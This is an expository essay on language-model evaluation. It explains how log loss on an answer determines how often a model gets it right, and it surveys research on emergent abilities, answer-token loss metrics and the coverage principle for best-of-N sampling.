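When a model learns to identify the culprit among the novel's ten suspects, its average loss falls by only 0.000018 nats per token, but its accuracy when asked who did it rises from 10 per cent to 100 per cent. The chance of a right answer depends only on the loss at the answer, however long the book is.

This dependence is exact. By the chain rule,

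probability of an answer = e^(−L)

where L is the sum of the log losses on the answer's tokens. A model that samples from its own probabilities produces the answer with this frequency. Training measures L by teacher forcing, but the formula also holds for generated text, because a model that has generated the answer correctly so far has the same tokens in its context as the book does.

| Log loss on the answer, in nats | Chance of producing it | Gain over the row above, in percentage points |
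|---|---|---|
| 6.91 | 0.1% | – |
| 4.61 | 1% | 0.9 |
| 2.30 | 10% | 9 |
| 0 | 100% | 90 |

In each row, the loss is 2.30 nats lower than in the row above, and the answer is ten times as likely. But the last 2.30-nat drop raises the answer's probability by a hundred times as many percentage points as the first. A model's loss on an answer can therefore fall a lot before a test of a few hundred questions shows any improvement.

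Accuracy can change even faster if the model always picks its most probable candidate. With two candidates, raising the probability of the right one from 0.49 to 0.51 saves 0.04 nats, but the model switches from always wrong to always right on that question.

The formula applies to one question at a time. If a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.1 on each of two questions, its average loss is 2.30 nats and 10 per cent of its sampled answers are right. If the probabilities are instead 1 and 0.01, the average loss is still 2.30 nats, but 50.5 per cent of its sampled answers are right.

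### Many decisions in a row

Suppose a proof requires twenty decisions, a single mistake ruins it, and the model gives the right option the same probability every time.

| Probability of each right decision | Loss on all twenty, in nats | Chance that all twenty are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13.86 | 0.0001% |
| 0.7 | 7.13 | 0.08% |
| 0.8 | 4.46 | 1.2% |
| 0.9 | 2.11 | 12% |
| 0.99 | 0.20 | 82% |
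| 0.999 | 0.02 | 98% |

In a 20-step proof, raising the probability of getting each step right from 0.9 to 0.99 saves 1.91 nats in total, which is less than a model saves by solving one problem instead of hedging evenly over ten answers. If the proof has 500 tokens, the average loss falls by 0.004 nats per token, while the success rate rises from 12 to 82 per cent. Raising the probability from 0.5 to 0.9 saves about six times as much loss, but raises the success rate only from about one in a million to 12 per cent.

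The table treats the decisions as independent. If a model is right on 90 per cent of decisions but makes all its mistakes in one proof out of ten, it completes 90 per cent of the proofs. A model that notices and repairs its mistakes also does better than the figures in the table.

### The dispute over sudden abilities

Researchers began arguing about curves like this in 2022. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) replied that the suddenness came mainly from how researchers scored the answers. The chance of getting all L tokens of an answer right is roughly the chance of getting one token right raised to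 the power L, so it can rise very sharply even if the loss per token falls smoothly as models grow.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition by OpenAI's GPT-3 models. Accuracy on the longer answers seemed to jump at a certain model size. When they scored the same outputs by how many tokens were wrong, the improvement was smooth. With more test questions, they also found that the small models' accuracy was above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, over 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scores.

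Later work found jumps that this doesn't explain. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that performance on two sets of exam questions began to improve only after pretraining loss fell below a threshold, even when measured by the probability of the right choice or the Brier score. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), lists modular arithmetic among the tasks that still show discontinuities under continuous measures.

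*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares models trained from different random starting points. On addition problems longer than those in training, it scores each model by its highest loss on any single token of the answer, a continuous counterpart of exact matching. The models still fell into separate clusters, so thresholds in the scoring can't be the whole cause. A computation that reduces loss only once it is complete, as in the star-graph puzzle, could produce such clusters.

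The scoring argument therefore explains some sudden gains but not all. Even where it applies, the sudden gain matters to anyone who needs the whole sum to be right.

### Equal averages, different abilities

Suppose a 1,000-token text contains ten independent ten-way decisions, each on one token, and a model that hedges on all ten averages 2 nats per token over the whole text. Two teams then improve the model in different ways.

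| Improvement | Average loss, in nats per token | Sampled answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.000 | 10% |
| Solves all ten decisions | 1.977 | 100% |
| Saves 0.023 nats on each of the other 990 tokens | 1.977 | 10% |
| Saves 0.05 nats on each of the other 990 tokens | 1.951 | 10% |

The models in the second and third rows have the same average loss, even though one learned to find the answers and the other learned the style. The model in the last row has the lowest loss, even though it still guesses the answers.

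Real models can differ in this way too. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022), larger models did better on tasks built from three kinds of artificial text than smaller models with the same pretraining loss. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compares models trained with different amounts of weight decay, a setting that shrinks a model's parameters during training. The version of OLMo-2-1B with the lowest pretraining loss, 2.609 nats per token, did noticeably worse after fine-tuning than versions with losses of 2.621 and 2.706. The largest gap between these losses is over 5,000 times the average saving from naming the novel's culprit. However, scores after fine-tuning also depend on how readily a model learns new tasks, so they don't show which model had the lower loss on answers before fine-tuning.

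Other recent evidence suggests that average loss predicts ability well when the training text stays the same. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) rely on a finding they credit to Mayilvahanan and colleagues, that models with the same training data and the same loss have the same abilities, even if they differ in size, design or tokeniser. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) compares several ways of stretching a limited supply of text. Average accuracy on five benchmarks followed a single curve against validation loss (the loss on text held out from training), regardless of method or model size. A likely reason is that models learning from the same text improve their wording and their answers together, so average loss can stand in for both.

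Changing the training text can break this link between loss and ability. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) compared models trained on two collections of text, C4 and RedPajama. On CoQA, a conversational question-answering test, RedPajama looked better when validation loss was measured on C4, but C4 looked better when it was measured on computer code.

They also re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18, or 39 per cent, improved smoothly and predictably as pretraining loss fell. This is consistent with the single curve, because two models with equal loss can have equal accuracy on a task even if accuracy stays flat over most of the range of losses and then rises sharply. Averaging over several tasks also hides irregularities in individual tasks.

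### Measuring the loss on the answer

We can check whether a model has learned to solve a problem by measuring its log loss on the tokens of the correct answer, given the question. In the example above, this loss falls from 2.30 nats to zero for the model that solves the decisions and stays at 2.30 for the model that improves only its style.

The measure is most useful for small models. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* uses it for GSM8K, TriviaQA and HumanEval, a set of programming problems, because small and medium-sized models get almost none of the answers right on these benchmarks. *Signal and Noise* (2025) reports that scoring benchmarks in bits per byte instead of by accuracy reduced the effect of random variation on almost all tasks and made small models' results better predictors of larger models' performance.

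*DataDecide* (2025) uses small models to predict which of 25 training collections will produce the best larger model. At most small scales, the probability that the small models assigned to the correct answer was at least as good a predictor as any other measure. Accuracy tended to predict better once the small models had more than about a tenth of the larger model's computing budget. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), which ranks the same collections, describes loss on generic text as a poor guide to task performance.

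Answer-token loss works much less well for comparing models from different developers. *Capability Salience Vector* (Ge, Xing and colleagues, 2025) used more than 50 open models, fitting a curve from loss to accuracy on the smaller ones to predict the accuracy of the larger ones. It compared predictions from the loss on all tokens of 550 benchmark examples, the loss on the correct answers alone, and a weighted loss in which some tokens count more than others. The table converts the mean squared errors of these predictions into typical errors in percentage points.

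| Benchmark | All tokens | Answer tokens | Weighted tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 15 | 18 | 4 |
| BBH (reasoning puzzles) | 24 | 29 | 5 |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 27 | 31 | 8 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 6 | 18 | 7 |

Answer-token loss did worst on all four. Ge and colleagues suggest that it depends too much on the kind of text each developer trained on, which may have made some models more familiar with a benchmark's format.

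The weighted loss did far better on three of the four. In a puzzle about people swapping coloured balls, the largest weights fell on tokens that a model can predict only by keeping track of the swaps. This fits the idea that the useful signal is in decision tokens, which can come well before the final answer. But the weights were fitted to other models' accuracies, so the method had more freedom to match the benchmarks than a plain average.

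Accuracy on multiple-choice questions also depends on the probabilities the model gives to wrong answers. Suppose a model gives the right choice a probability of 0.02 and the only wrong choice 0.01, with the rest going to other wordings. After more training, it gives the right choice 0.04 and the wrong one 0.05. Its loss on the right answer has fallen by 0.69 nats, but it now picks the wrong answer.

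Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, measured how much this matters in five families of models. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the log probability of the right answer correlated above 0.75 with training compute for about 90 per cent of the questions. When they divided the probability of the right answer by the total for all the listed choices, this held for only 40 per cent. Accuracy correlated even more weakly with compute.

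The negative logarithm of that share is the log loss over the candidates alone. In the two-choice example, it rises from 0.41 to 0.81 nats, as it should when the decision gets worse. Because this loss leaves out most of the effect of format and wording, it is closer to what solving saves, but it is harder to forecast from a model's size and training.

### Coverage

When a program or a person can check answers, a model may not need a high chance of success on each attempt. In the proof with twenty decisions, a model that gets each one right with probability 0.9 succeeds 12 per cent of the time. If it writes 16 independent proofs, at least one is right 87 per cent of the time.

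Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Coverage Principle*, build a theory on this observation. Let P(y | x) be the probability of a complete response y to a prompt x in the training data, and let Q(y | x) be the probability the model gives it. Their coverage profile is

Cov_N = the probability that P(y | x)/Q(y | x) ≥ N

for a prompt and response drawn from the data. It is the share of responses that the model makes at least N times too unlikely, so a low value is good. In terms of log loss, it is the share of responses on which the model loses at least ln N nats more than the true distribution would. Forward KL divergence is the average of this extra loss, and an average can be a poor guide to how often a threshold is crossed.

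| Extra loss on complete responses | Forward KL, in nats | Cov₁₆ |
|---|---|---|
| 3 nats on every response | 3 | 100% |
| None on 95% of responses, 100 nats on the other 5% | 5 | 5% |

The threshold for N = 16 is 2.77 nats. The second model has the higher divergence, but far fewer responses are too unlikely under it to appear in a reasonable number of samples.

Chen and colleagues prove that good coverage is both necessary and sufficient for best-of-N sampling, in which one draws N responses and keeps the best. N samples suffice, up to logarithmic factors, provided that good responses are reasonably common in the training data. A low divergence implies good coverage, since Cov_N is at most the divergence divided by (ln N − 1), but this bound can be very loose. With a divergence of 5 nats, it guarantees a Cov_N below 10 per cent only when N exceeds about 10²², although the second model in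 the table already has 5 per cent at N = 16.

The bound gets worse as responses get longer, because the divergence for a complete response adds up over its tokens. If a model can't handle a certain kind of prompt, its extra loss there may grow with every token. In the coverage profile, such a response counts once, however far it exceeds the threshold.

One of their experiments tests this with small transformers that find paths through layered graphs. Most of the graphs, 94 per cent, have only one valid path. Another 5 per cent have two valid nodes in half of their layers, and a rule too hard for the model to learn determines which node the training data use. A model that hedged evenly between the two nodes and predicted everything else perfectly would have an extra loss on these graphs of 2.77, 5.55 and 8.32 nats with 8, 16 and 24 layers. Its divergence over all the graphs would be 0.14,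 0.28 and 0.42 nats, but its Cov₁₆ would be 5 per cent at every length. By the end of training, the actual models' divergence also grew in proportion to path length, while their coverage didn't depend on it.

Rare answers also affect the two measures differently. Suppose one response in 10,000 is "yes" and the rest are "no". A sample of 1,000 responses has a 90 per cent chance of containing no "yes", and the maximum likelihood estimate then gives "yes" a probability of zero. This makes the forward divergence infinite, even though the model leaves only 0.01 per cent of responses uncovered.

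The main theorem generalises this example. It bounds the coverage of the maximum likelihood model without depending explicitly on response length, and the largest part of the bound can shrink as N grows. For one simplified class of language models, the bound replaces length with a quantity that reflects how much the next token varies given the text before it. A long response with only a few uncertain tokens therefore behaves like a short one.

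The theorem assumes that one of the permitted models matches the data distribution exactly and that training finds the model with the highest likelihood. Chen and colleagues also find that, with ordinary gradient descent, coverage can still get worse with length unless each update is rescaled by the size of the gradient. They acknowledge that pretraining text isn't normally divided into prompts and responses, and that prompts used later may differ from those in training.

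In another experiment, lower loss came with worse coverage. The paths in the training data followed one rule on 90 per cent of the graphs and the opposite rule on the rest. The prompt determined which rule applied, but this was too hard for the model to work out. The next table shows the calculated results for two ways of hedging between the two paths.

| Probabilities for the common and rare rules | Expected loss, in nats | Right in one sample | At least one right in 4 | At least one right in 12 |
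|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.693 | 50% | 93.8% | 99.98% |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.325 | 82% | 93.4% | 97.2% |

The second model is calibrated and has less than half the first model's loss, but it fails more often over twelve attempts because it rarely tries the path for the rare rule. The earlier finding that fine-tuning can reduce success over many samples involved overconfident models. Here the loss falls because the model's probabilities have become more accurate.

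Similarly, the trained model's divergence fell throughout fine-tuning, while its coverage improved at first and then got worse as it came to favour the common rule. Choosing the version with the lowest divergence therefore gave worse results over many attempts than choosing an earlier one. Chen and colleagues did better by comparing saved versions in pairs on the same set of responses. For each version, they found the rival that most often gave a response at least N times as much probability, and they picked the version for which this happened least often. This method requires only the models' probabilities, whereas computing the coverage profile requires the true distribution, which is unknown for human text.

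For problems with worked solutions, coverage of complete responses may be too strict a standard, because a model can reach the right answer by reasoning that differs from anything in the data. Chen and colleagues therefore also define coverage for the answer alone, adding up the probabilities of all the lines of reasoning that lead to it. A model that words its proofs unusually could have a high loss on every textbook solution and still cover nearly all the answers.
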